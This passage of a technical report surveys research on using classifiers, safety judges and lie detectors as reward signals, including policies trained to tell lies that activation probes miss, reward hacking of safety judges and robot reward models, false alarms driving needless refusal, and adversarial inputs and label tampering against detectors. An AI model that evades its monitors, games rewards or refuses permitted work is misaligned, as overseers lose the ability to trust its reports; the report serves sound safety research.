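At this steering strength, points don't affect which action is chosen, so random choice is the fairest baseline. Relative to random choice, the learned classifiers achieved 71 percent of the possible reduction in killing and 54 percent in deception, but only 13 percent in unfair treatment, where the classifier was least accurate.

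Mujtaba and colleagues applied these classifiers after training, so the agents could not adapt to their errors. They also tested a method from Pan and colleagues that penalizes predicted harm during training. It lowered deception from 142 to 98, and the agent lost only about 2 of its 30 points, but Mujtaba and colleagues did not test the same method with true labels. All the classifiers in these game experiments were small, so the gaps are weak evidence of how large a gap to expect with a current language model.

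### Training against a safety judge in 2026

Newer work trains on one judge and measures harm with others. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On test data, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. During training, another model, Qwen3Guard, scored every response without affecting the reward. The researchers tracked how often, on harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard judged a response harmful and Jev confidently passed it.

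When the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm, the harm that Jev missed became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. In the main run, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of responses. The harm that Jev detected usually fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

The result changed when the researchers turned the same judge's output into a yes-or-no reward. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both on Llama. A developer who checked only HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, would have seen an improvement, because the success rate of harmful requests there fell from 28.7 to about 16.5 percent.

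The probabilities did better than yes-or-no rewards, even though a graded score can reward an agent for making a lie look slightly less suspicious. Either of two effects might explain the difference. A yes-or-no reward treats every response below the threshold as equally good, so it doesn't push the policy from barely acceptable responses to clearly safe ones. It also left 92 percent of the groups of responses to harmful prompts with identical rewards and therefore no training signal, compared with 70 to 75 percent for probabilities. Two runs on one model are not enough to establish the cause.

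The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two people checked 200 late responses from the probability runs. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, they judged only 13.3 percent harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. Some of the increase under yes-or-no rewards may therefore come from harmless responses. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where a second reference judge found no significant change.

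The choice of judge also affects the result. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, an open classifier, as the reward, missed harm showed no clear change as measured by Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs as measured by the second reference judge. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily catch more harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If the two detectors' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 in the earlier formula for two detectors. In the human check, ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them.

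### How false alarms teach refusal

A refusal almost never looks harmful to a classifier, while a real answer always carries some risk of a false alarm. Suppose a helpful answer is worth v, a refusal is worth nothing, and the classifier wrongly flags answers on a certain topic with probability f. Under a penalty of ν, the agent does better to refuse whenever

$$f>\frac{v}{\nu}$$

With v = 1 and a penalty of ν = 10, refusal covers every topic with a false-alarm rate above 10 percent. Raising the penalty to 50 extends refusal to topics with a rate above 2 percent.

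If v is zero, any false-alarm rate is enough. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose only training reward came from a safety classifier. It became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. A reward that also penalized excessive refusal avoided this and raised the WildGuard safety score from about 60 to over 97.

Mu and colleagues had a similar problem with human labels: their first model trained on them had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data included a refusal marked as a bad reply, so the reward model's data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety examples made up just 1 percent of that data, but this was enough to cause the over-refusal. The researchers added bad refusals and trained again, which produced the model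 that answered 84.7 percent of harmless prompts. In their own method, replacing a small grader with a larger one left safety about the same and reduced needless refusals.

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. In some runs, they sent the responses that Jev was unsure about to GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones in a sample. The Llama policies trained this way refused 39 and 50 percent of the harmless but borderline prompts in one benchmark, compared with 16 and 26 percent for those trained on Jev alone. The Qwen policies showed no consistent difference. The Qwen policies trained on Jev alone refused 48 and 77 percent, up from 18 percent before training, although Jev had raised no confident false alarms in testing. False alarms are therefore one cause of needless refusal but probably not the only one.

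Increasing model size doesn't remove the incentive. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using a simple scoring rule that favoured refusal. An independent judge classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking and 18.3 percent of the largest model's. More than half of the largest model's responses were still worse than before this training. Comparing answers with a reference answer lowered that model's rate of reward hacking to 11.9 percent.

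Developers now often reward useful answers alongside safe ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a separate judge to discourage refusals of harmless prompts. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score, a judge preferred the Llama policies to the original model in 53 and 59 percent of comparisons, up from 23 and 34 percent. OpenAI's method for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), judges the harmfulness of the output instead of the request. It scales the penalty with severity and gives credit for partial or indirect help. In OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-5 was more helpful than the older o3 and safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

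### Rare harms leave the least evidence

The worst harms are often the rarest, so classifiers have the fewest examples of them. In MACHIAVELLI, killing and trespassing each have about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. The killing classifier of Mujtaba and colleagues found 94 percent of killings, but its other scores imply that only about 11 percent of its alarms were correct. A false alarm in a game only steers the agent to another action, but alarms this unreliable in a chatbot's reward would strongly encourage it to refuse requests.

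The 94 percent is also less certain than it looks. If it came from 100 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 97 percent. A kind of harm that makes up one in a hundred cases, like the missed style of lie in the shop, would have a 37 percent chance of not appearing in such a test.

Choosing a classifier by overall accuracy can even mean choosing the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second model, trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. It was worse at recognizing immoral actions, and agents steered by it caused more harm in total (2.44 against 1.90) but less of the most severe kind (0.040 against 0.054 per episode). Because severe harm was so rare, chance may have affected that last comparison.

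Successful training makes harmful examples even scarcer. After the first round, Dai and colleagues' policy handled most of the existing safety prompts well, so people had to search for new failures. If serious harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, finding 100 natural examples means reviewing about a million conversations. Reviewers cannot use the classifier to narrow the search, because it would leave out the harmful conversations it fails to detect.

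## Deception detectors inside the training signal

A deception detector has to judge what the speaker had reason to believe as well as what they said. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that a parcel has left the warehouse when it hasn't. The same message is an honest mistake if the order record wrongly shows the parcel as sent, but a lie if the agent has just read that the parcel is still on the shelf.

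### What the detectors read

Detectors can look for signs of belief in several places. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compare three kinds of evidence:

- **Text.** A language-model judge reads the reply and any written reasoning that came before it.
- **Answer probabilities.** A classifier asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and looks at how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
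- **Activations.** A probe reads the model's internal state as it writes the reply, or as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?".

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Lies are hard to label under this definition, even in the laboratory. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Proving that a model holds such a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build verified test cases from lies that leave some detectable sign.

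Deception is not limited to lying, since a true statement can mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some published "deception probes" were trained on labels for lying, so they may measure something narrower than the proposition "deceive" in a specification.

### A definition that a dataset can settle

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) avoids most of these difficulties by using a narrow definition, under which a response is deceptive if the preceding context directly contradicts it. The context determines what the model had reason to believe, so nobody has to establish what it "really" believed.

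The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each contains background facts, some embarrassing or sensitive, along with a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a filtering fault has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, and the deceptive one denies that anything went wrong.

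The detector is a logistic regression, a classifier that gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Its inputs are activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the response. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the data and varied its threshold to get different true positive rates. On this data, it caught most lies with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, but catching more than 99 percent of them required a false positive rate above 10 percent.

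### Labels that favour a missed lie

The detector's verdict decides who labels a response. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller who recognizes lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who finds a convincing lie more attractive than the truth. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

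As in the shop example, a lie that the detector misses gets a higher reward than the truth. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to tell such lies, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge.

These rewards then determine which answer in each pair the labels mark as preferred. With rewards R_d for the lie and R_t for the truth,

$$P(\text{lie preferred})=\frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_d}+e^{R_t}}$$

The probability is 73 percent for a missed lie and 12 percent for a caught one. (Cundy and Gleave write 5 percent for the second figure, but their formula gives 12.)

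They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and then trained the policy with GRPO, the algorithm from the rubric studies. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from what the current policy writes, while DPO is off-policy because other models wrote its examples in advance.

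Developers have a financial reason to use such a scheme. Suppose one response in ten is a lie and the budget allows expensive labels for 15 percent of responses. If developers choose which responses to label at random, lies receive an average reward of about 1.5, more than truthful responses do. If they use a detector with a true positive rate of 80 percent to choose the same number of responses, the average reward for lies falls to −0.4. This comparison from Cundy and Gleave assumes that the policy doesn't adapt to the detector.

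### Policies that lied when the average lie did not pay

With GRPO, the trained policies were mostly honest when the detector's true positive rate was high, but lied in more than 85 percent of their responses once it fell below about 75 percent. That threshold is uncertain, since other passages of the paper put it nearer 70 or 60 percent. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25 percent at realistic true positive rates. Before this training, the model lied in about 22 percent of responses.

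The rewards alone would not lead one to expect so much lying. If the detector caught every kind of lie at the same rate t, a lie would earn on average

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so lying would get a higher reward only if t were below one third. The formula comes from Cundy and Gleave's paper, but the one-third threshold and the third and fourth columns of the next table were calculated for this report. The table covers three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined on 100 prompts each.

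| Training | True positive rate | Average reward for a lie at that rate | Pairs in which the labels prefer the lie | Lies by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, a typical lie from the dataset earns much less than the truth, and the labels rank the truth higher in most pairs. The policy still lied almost all the time, so its lies cannot have been typical. Nearly all of the policy's responses scored below the detector threshold used in training, although the same detector caught 57 percent of the lies in the dataset. The policy had concentrated on lies that the detector missed, as the shop's agent does when it adopts the missed style.

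Many of these lies still scored well above truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false positives.

### Why sampling its own responses matters

GRPO and DPO used the same prompts and labelled pairs, and Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference in their deception rates mainly to exploration. GRPO generates eight responses to each prompt and learns which of them the reward model scores highest, so it can learn which lies score higher than the truth. DPO trains on one fixed pair per prompt. It can learn that lies are labelled as preferred more often when the detector is weak, but it gets little information about which lies those are. As this explanation predicts, DPO's deception rates stayed fairly close to the share of pairs in which the lie was labelled as preferred.

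However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because DPO also lacks a separate reward model and uses a different training objective. DPO's safety also has drawbacks, since on-policy methods usually produce better models and limited exploration also makes good behaviour harder to discover.

A more accurate reward model increased deception. When Cundy and Gleave trained one directly on the reward values instead of on noisy preferences, GRPO policies became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the ordinary reward model. Such a model still has to learn from examples which lies the detector misses. With 58,500 training pairs, a detector with a true positive rate of 70 percent misses about 17,500 lies, while one with a rate of 95 percent misses about 2,900. A high true positive rate therefore protects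 partly by making the profitable lies hard to learn, even though they remain profitable.

As the true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share of missed lies that this reward model recognized as lies rose from about 35 to 55 percent, and the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25 to 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's modest improvement can explain the whole jump.

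The earlier formula for KL-penalized training suggests one reason why the change could be so abrupt. These runs used a penalty weight of 0.1. At that weight, if a policy starts out lying 20 percent of the time and lies earn 0.2 less than the truth, the optimal policy lies 3 percent of the time. If lies earn 0.2 more, it lies 65 percent of the time. A small error in the estimated rewards can therefore move a policy from one case to the other.

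### The KL penalty as a source of honesty

The reference model in these experiments is mostly honest, so the KL penalty also discourages lying. Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty's weight, β, at two detector settings.

At a detector true positive rate of about 68 percent, the deception rate depended on the penalty weight β. With β below 0.05, about 90 percent of responses were lies that the detector missed, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. At a true positive rate of about 91 percent, β had much less effect, probably because the reward model's training data contained too few missed lies for it to learn what they had in common. DPO policies trained at a similar true positive rate lied in under 10 percent of responses at every β tested.

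The penalty helps only because the reference model is honest. If the reference were deceptive, the penalty would preserve deception just as well. The KL-budget bound likewise depends on how common undetected violations are at the start. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the responses also degraded into a single template, which a developer would probably notice. At the default of 0.1, the responses were varied and fluent, including those of the deceptive policies.

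### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave expected detectors to work better on larger models, which seem to represent deception more clearly. The detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random truthful response, rose from 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But Cundy and Gleave also expected scale to hurt, because larger reward models learn from fewer examples and so may learn which lies a detector misses even when missed lies are rare. They also warn that training for reasoning models uses ever weaker KL penalties. Their GRPO runs, on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, were too noisy to show a trend.

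In a follow-up from the same group, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of scale outweighed the drawbacks in this setting. They trained Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.15 for every model. When the detector used for labelling had a true positive rate of 99 percent, undetected deception fell from 34 percent of responses at 1 billion parameters to 14 percent at 405 billion. They counted a lie as undetected if the detector missed it at a threshold that was the same for all models and less sensitive than the one used in labelling.

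As expected, detectors improved with scale, and at true positive rates of 80 percent or less, larger reward models also favored undetected lies more clearly. But larger reference models were more honest to begin with, which seems to have offset this preference. In most conditions, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for missed lies predicted the final deception rate about equally well. This evidence is correlational, and the largest model had only one run per setting.

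Deception also increased more gradually as the detector's true positive rate fell than it had in the 2025 study. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect this is mainly because KL control was different and the reward model was trained for less time. The sharp turning point near 75 percent is therefore specific to one training setup and isn't a general safety threshold.

### When nobody checks the detector

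In the experiments so far, a reliable labeller corrected the detector's false alarms, but the shop's reward machine has no such labeller. Both papers also test a setup closer to the shop's, in which every flagged response gets −1, whether or not it is honest.

If the detector flags a share f of honest responses, the truth then earns 1 − 2f on average. A lie caught at a fixed rate t still earns 2 − 3t, so lying pays when

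$$t<\frac{1+2f}{3}$$

A false positive rate of 10 percent raises the break-even true positive rate from 33 to 40 percent, and a false positive rate of 50 percent raises it to 67 percent. The policy can also learn about the detector from false alarms, since it can earn more by avoiding whatever triggers them. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception fell as the detector improved but rose again in one policy at a true positive rate of 95 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest responses. A possible reason is that the truth still earns more than a lie under the formula, with averages of 0 and −0.97 at a true positive rate of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 50 percent.

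Detectors often had high false positive rates when their training data did not match the task. One detector, trained on other models' responses, flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses. In the shop, a detector with that false positive rate would reject most honest conversations within a few messages.

### What the experiments leave out

Both papers train policies only on DolusChat, where each training pair contains one lie and one truthful answer. Real preference data rarely offers such a clear choice. The labellers follow a fixed formula, and nothing measures whether an honest answer is also useful. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector's training data, the policy's training data and the test data all come from the same source, which favours the detector. Each example involves only a single response, so the results don't show how missed lies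 add up over a conversation under G(not deceive).

A developer runs the policy's response through an unchanged copy of the original model and applies the detector's probe to that copy's activations, so the policy in training can influence the verdict only through its text. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained the probe on the finished policies' activations and found about the same rate of undetected deception. This supports their measurements, but it doesn't show what would happen if the training signal came from the policy's own activations. They also used the detector only for labelling, and they note that other researchers saw models evade probes used as a direct penalty, unless the KL penalty or the probe's penalty was strong enough.

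GPT-4o labeled which responses were lies in the final evaluation. Its labels matched human labels 91 percent of the time in the first paper, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 93 percent deception rate from an 8 percent rate, but not to measure the lower rate precisely. The results also depend on how deception is defined. For one policy, GPT-4o labeled 57.5 percent of responses deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74 percent under stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. A person reviewed the 33 responses that received different labels and agreed with the stricter version in 28 cases. The 2025 results may therefore understate deception in the broader sense that matters to a customer.

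### Can detectors reach the rates that training needs?

Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90 percent on relevant data. Work from 2026 suggests this is hard to achieve outside a matched dataset. An earlier probe was reported to have a true positive rate of at least 96 percent with 1 percent false positives, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The corrected rate was 73.2 percent. The data and models differ from those in the DolusChat experiments, but a rate that low would have put Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs close to their turning point.

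A detector with a high AUC can still miss most lies at the threshold a reward uses, because AUC averages over all thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases when the threshold allowed 2 percent false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it allowed 1 percent. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a true positive rate of 18.9 percent would give lies an average reward of 1.43, so lying would be advantageous even for a policy that had learned nothing about the detector.

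How well detectors work also depends on the source of the lie. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models that were prompted to lie, and detection was generally better on more capable models. They then trained models to hide a behaviour and checked that the models' written reasoning showed knowledge of that behaviour. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

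| Detector | Prompted lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activation probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge that read the models' reasoning did better on the trained models, at 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers tested only the trained models' responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. None of these models had been trained against a detector, so the detectors' low scores come from a change in the kind of lie, not from optimization pressure.

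One explanation is that models represent different forms of deception differently. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is more favourable to probes, cites evidence for this and suggests that a general detector may need richer training data and more flexible probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar gap within DolusChat itself. Most of the lies they collected from their own models came from prompts that asked for deception, and the detector separated these from truthful responses almost perfectly. Of the minority that appeared without such instruction, the detector flagged only 9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. Some of the labels are debatable, since several responses labeled as lies disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But detectors learn mostly from instructed lies, and an agent in training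 would lie without being told to.

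## Adversarial inputs to the detectors

A detector can fail on a new kind of lie by chance or because a search selected that lie for its effect on the detector. In the second case, the lie is an adversarial input, meaning one chosen so that a model misclassifies it.

Adversarial inputs to a detector can come from an outside party or from the trained policy. An outsider usually changes the detector's label without changing the facts, as when a customer words a message so that a shop's resolution detector labels an open complaint as settled. The policy's own behaviour is the detector's input, so the policy changes the label by changing what happens.

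### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear detector, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i$$

A positive score means "lie". Suppose each input can shift by at most e. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out, the most damaging change shifts every input by the full e, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

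$$e\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

This total grows with the number of inputs, although no single input has moved by more than e.

A probe might read 4,096 activations with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and give a lie a score of 1.5, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 82 percent. If every activation shifts by 0.05 in the worst direction, the score falls by 0.05 × 0.01 × 4,096, or about 2.05, although each shift contributes only 0.0005. The new score of −0.55 corresponds to a probability of 37 percent, so the probe no longer flags the lie. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the score by 0.0005 × √4,096, or about 0.03, so a developer who tested the probe with random noise would see almost no effect.

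Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent when each pixel could shift by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable to people. Neural networks trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial images, about the same as a network without that training.

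The arithmetic is exact for a linear detector, such as the logistic regression that Cundy and Gleave used to detect lies. It is a less certain explanation of why deep networks fail, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are far from linear even near an input, especially in adversarial directions.

Another explanation for adversarial inputs is geometric and doesn't rely on linearity. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves that, on a simple synthetic dataset, any model's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, for example, a detector that errs on 0.1 percent of points has a mistake within about 0.14 radii of a typical point, while two random points are about 1.4 radii apart. At least on data shaped like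 this, a detector with very low test error can still have a mistake close to almost every input.

### Search without access to the weights

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the worst direction from the model itself. Reinforcement learning doesn't need to. A standard form of its update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat R(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

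where θ stands for the policy's parameters and R̂(x) is the reward that the detectors gave to behaviour x. The detector enters only through that number. If one of eight sampled replies happens to contain a phrase that lowers its deception score, the update makes the phrase more likely, and later samples vary it further. Over thousands of updates, many slight advantages can accumulate. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to know that a detector exists, let alone to want to fool it.

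Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to search for adversarial inputs to reward models. Using only the scores from two reward models, they rewarded a language model for responses that the target model rated above average and the other rated very low. They tested three leading reward models of the time, and human judges confirmed that the target model had preferred the worse of two responses in 79 to 100 percent of the sampled cases.

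Ordinary training was much less effective at finding these mistakes. When the researchers trained a policy on each reward model for three times as long as was useful, the same test succeeded in only 18 to 24 percent of cases. These policies often wrote good responses with quirks, such as too much formatting. A reward model can have many serious faults that a given training run never reaches, so the results of a deliberate search overstate what that run would find.

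### Tampering from outside

The main study of outside attacks on reward machines is Nodari's (2023) master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*. The machine's state stores what the agent needs to remember, but the labelling function supplies that information. Nodari argues that this makes the labelling function the exposed part of a trained agent. Developers fix the machine's structure before training, and the rewards no longer matter afterwards, but the machine still changes state in response to labels. The labels may also come from a separate program, perhaps a vision model on another server, and travel over a network.

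In this threat model, an outside attacker wants the agent to fail. The attacker has no access during training and needs little or no knowledge of the agent's inner workings, but can change the detector's labels before they reach the agent. This corrupts the detector's output rather than its input, but the reward machine ends up in the same state as if the detector had misjudged the scene.

Nodari tested the agents in three small simulated worlds that they could only partly observe. The agents succeeded in every episode without interference. The table shows how often they failed when each label had a 50 percent chance of being randomly corrupted. It covers ten agents per world, all trained with extra rewards for progress.

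| World | Arbitrary labels replaced the true ones | True events went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 51% | 12% |
| Keys World | 79% | 64% |
| Symbol World | 7% | 0.01% |

False events did more damage than missing ones in all three worlds. In Symbol World, the agent first learns which symbol to fetch, and in every failure under arbitrary labels, it went to the wrong symbol. A false label at the wrong moment apparently put the reward machine into the state for a different goal, which the agent then pursued competently.

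Deliberately chosen deletions could do more harm than random ones, but they usually had to affect many labels. Cookie World agents failed in every episode only when the interference affected 73 to 93 percent of labels. In Keys World, however, one agent failed in 66 percent of episodes after changes to less than 0.3 percent of its labels. It was the only usable agent of the ten trained there without progress rewards, so this result is weak evidence about agents in general. The ten trained there with progress rewards failed in only 1 to 4 percent of episodes under the same kinds of interference, and agents trained this way were mostly more robust in the other worlds too.

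These agents had stopped learning, and their labels were correct until the outsider changed them. The results measure how heavily an agent can depend on its labels, but provide no evidence about whether an agent would learn to cause labelling errors that increase its reward.

### Routes open to the policy

A policy in training can get a wrong label from a detector in four broad ways. It can enter states unlike the detector's training data, make a failure look like a success, write text directed at a language-model judge, or interfere with the sensor or record that the detector reads.

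**Unfamiliar states.** Singh, Yang and colleagues trained robots from camera images with a learned success classifier as the reward in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). They warn that a policy can reach states the classifier never saw in training, where it wrongly reports success. Ruling this out would require examples of failure from the entire state space. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes the same problem. When Singh and colleagues could ask a person about only a few states, choosing those with the highest predicted success worked better than choosing the most uncertain ones. This fits their account, since training pushes the policy toward states that the classifier rates highly, and only those can be false successes.

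An agent can behave in a new way without giving the detectors new inputs. When Li and colleagues' agents picked up three boxes in turn, the sequence was new, but each detector had to handle only a familiar part of it.

The best robot evidence comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The rewards came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera frames against an instruction. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

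The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8 percent of trials before training, 24 percent after training on Robometer and 10 percent after training on the true signal.

A developer could easily have missed this, because success was rising and the reward model looked accurate. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. In related runs, its standard success test accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 percent of real successes.

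Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the earlier formula for KL-penalized training. When the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome c becomes more common if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat R\mid c]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat R]$$

Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer only had to score higher than the average attempt, not higher than success, and most attempts achieved very little.

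The researchers then used this reasoning to predict results on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Here the arm chose between the two cubes, so the relevant comparison was between their scores. In the one arrangement where the researchers predicted an increase, the rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. In the other two, it fell to zero.

The appearance of movement seems to have caused the error. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the final drawer scenes with all the unnamed objects back in their starting places, and rewarded the policy on those images, wrong-drawer failures no longer clearly increased. The arm was already opening the wrong drawer before training, so it learned to repeat a failure that looked like progress rather than inventing a new way to fool the detector.

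This matters for reward machines because a false success can also start the next stage of a task. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the reward model of the same name, reports that this happened with another reward model, RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object, which let the policy move on to the next stage.

**Text addressed to the judge.** Policies trained on rubrics learned to claim that their own answers were correct, which is direct evidence that training can produce false claims about the work. The rubric experiments don't show that training also leads to replies that tell the judge how to grade. For now, that concern rests on an analogy with outsiders who plant instructions in text that a model reads.

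**The sensor.** If the shop's agent could write to the payment log, it could enter a refund that nobody had sent. The detector would read the log correctly and still report a false "resolved". The experiments on learned propositions provide no direct evidence of such tampering, partly because their designs gave the agent no access to the source of the labels. Simulators supplied the state to Li and colleagues' detectors, and Cundy and Gleave's probe read an unchanged copy of the original model. Nodari's results show that corrupted labels can be a serious problem, but an outsider, rather than the agent, corrupted them.

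### What adversarial training can promise

Adversarial training adds adversarial inputs with correct labels to a detector's training data. For the linear detector, it can use the worst case directly. Let y be 1 for a lie and −1 for a true statement. The worst permitted shift always reduces the margin y·s(x) by e Σ|wᵢ|, so training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\Big(1+\exp\big(e\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|-y\,s(x)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

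In the earlier example, the probe will detect any lie with a score above 2.05, no matter how the activations shift within the limit of 0.05. This guarantee depends on the limit, and a policy can replace its entire reply, which may move the activations much further.

Deep networks offer less certainty even within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced one network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The network's average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81 percent.

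For reward models, the benefit is mainly that policies can train longer before things go wrong. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 responses found by their search, each marked as worse than an ordinary response. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps. In their synthetic tests, peak quality rose only slightly. Adding more examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

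*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found a benefit from adversarially training reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained on these models, and the policies drifted less from their starting point. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from a reward model with fewer faults.

The search also has the same limitation as a gold judge. It identifies bad responses by the disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any response that both wrongly score highly.

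After two rounds, Bukharin and colleagues' search no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little gain. The detector may still have made mistakes that this kind of search could not find. A policy that continues to learn starts a new search against the improved detector, with its own starting point and range of behaviour. Developers can keep retraining the detector on what the policy does. *SERL* compares this pair to a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to spot them. The detector's reliability then depends on whether correct labels arrive faster than the policy finds new mistakes.

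## Ways to reduce exploitation of detectors

Developers can keep a detector useful as a reward by retraining it on the policy's own behaviour, limiting the search, combining it with other detectors, changing which criteria count, or filtering the experience that the agent learns from. Each method helps with some kinds of error but not others.

### Limiting the search

KL penalties, early stopping and off-policy training make a policy less likely to learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, but they don't correct those mistakes. A KL budget limits how common an undetected violation can become. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a strong KL penalty kept the policies mostly honest because the reference model was honest.

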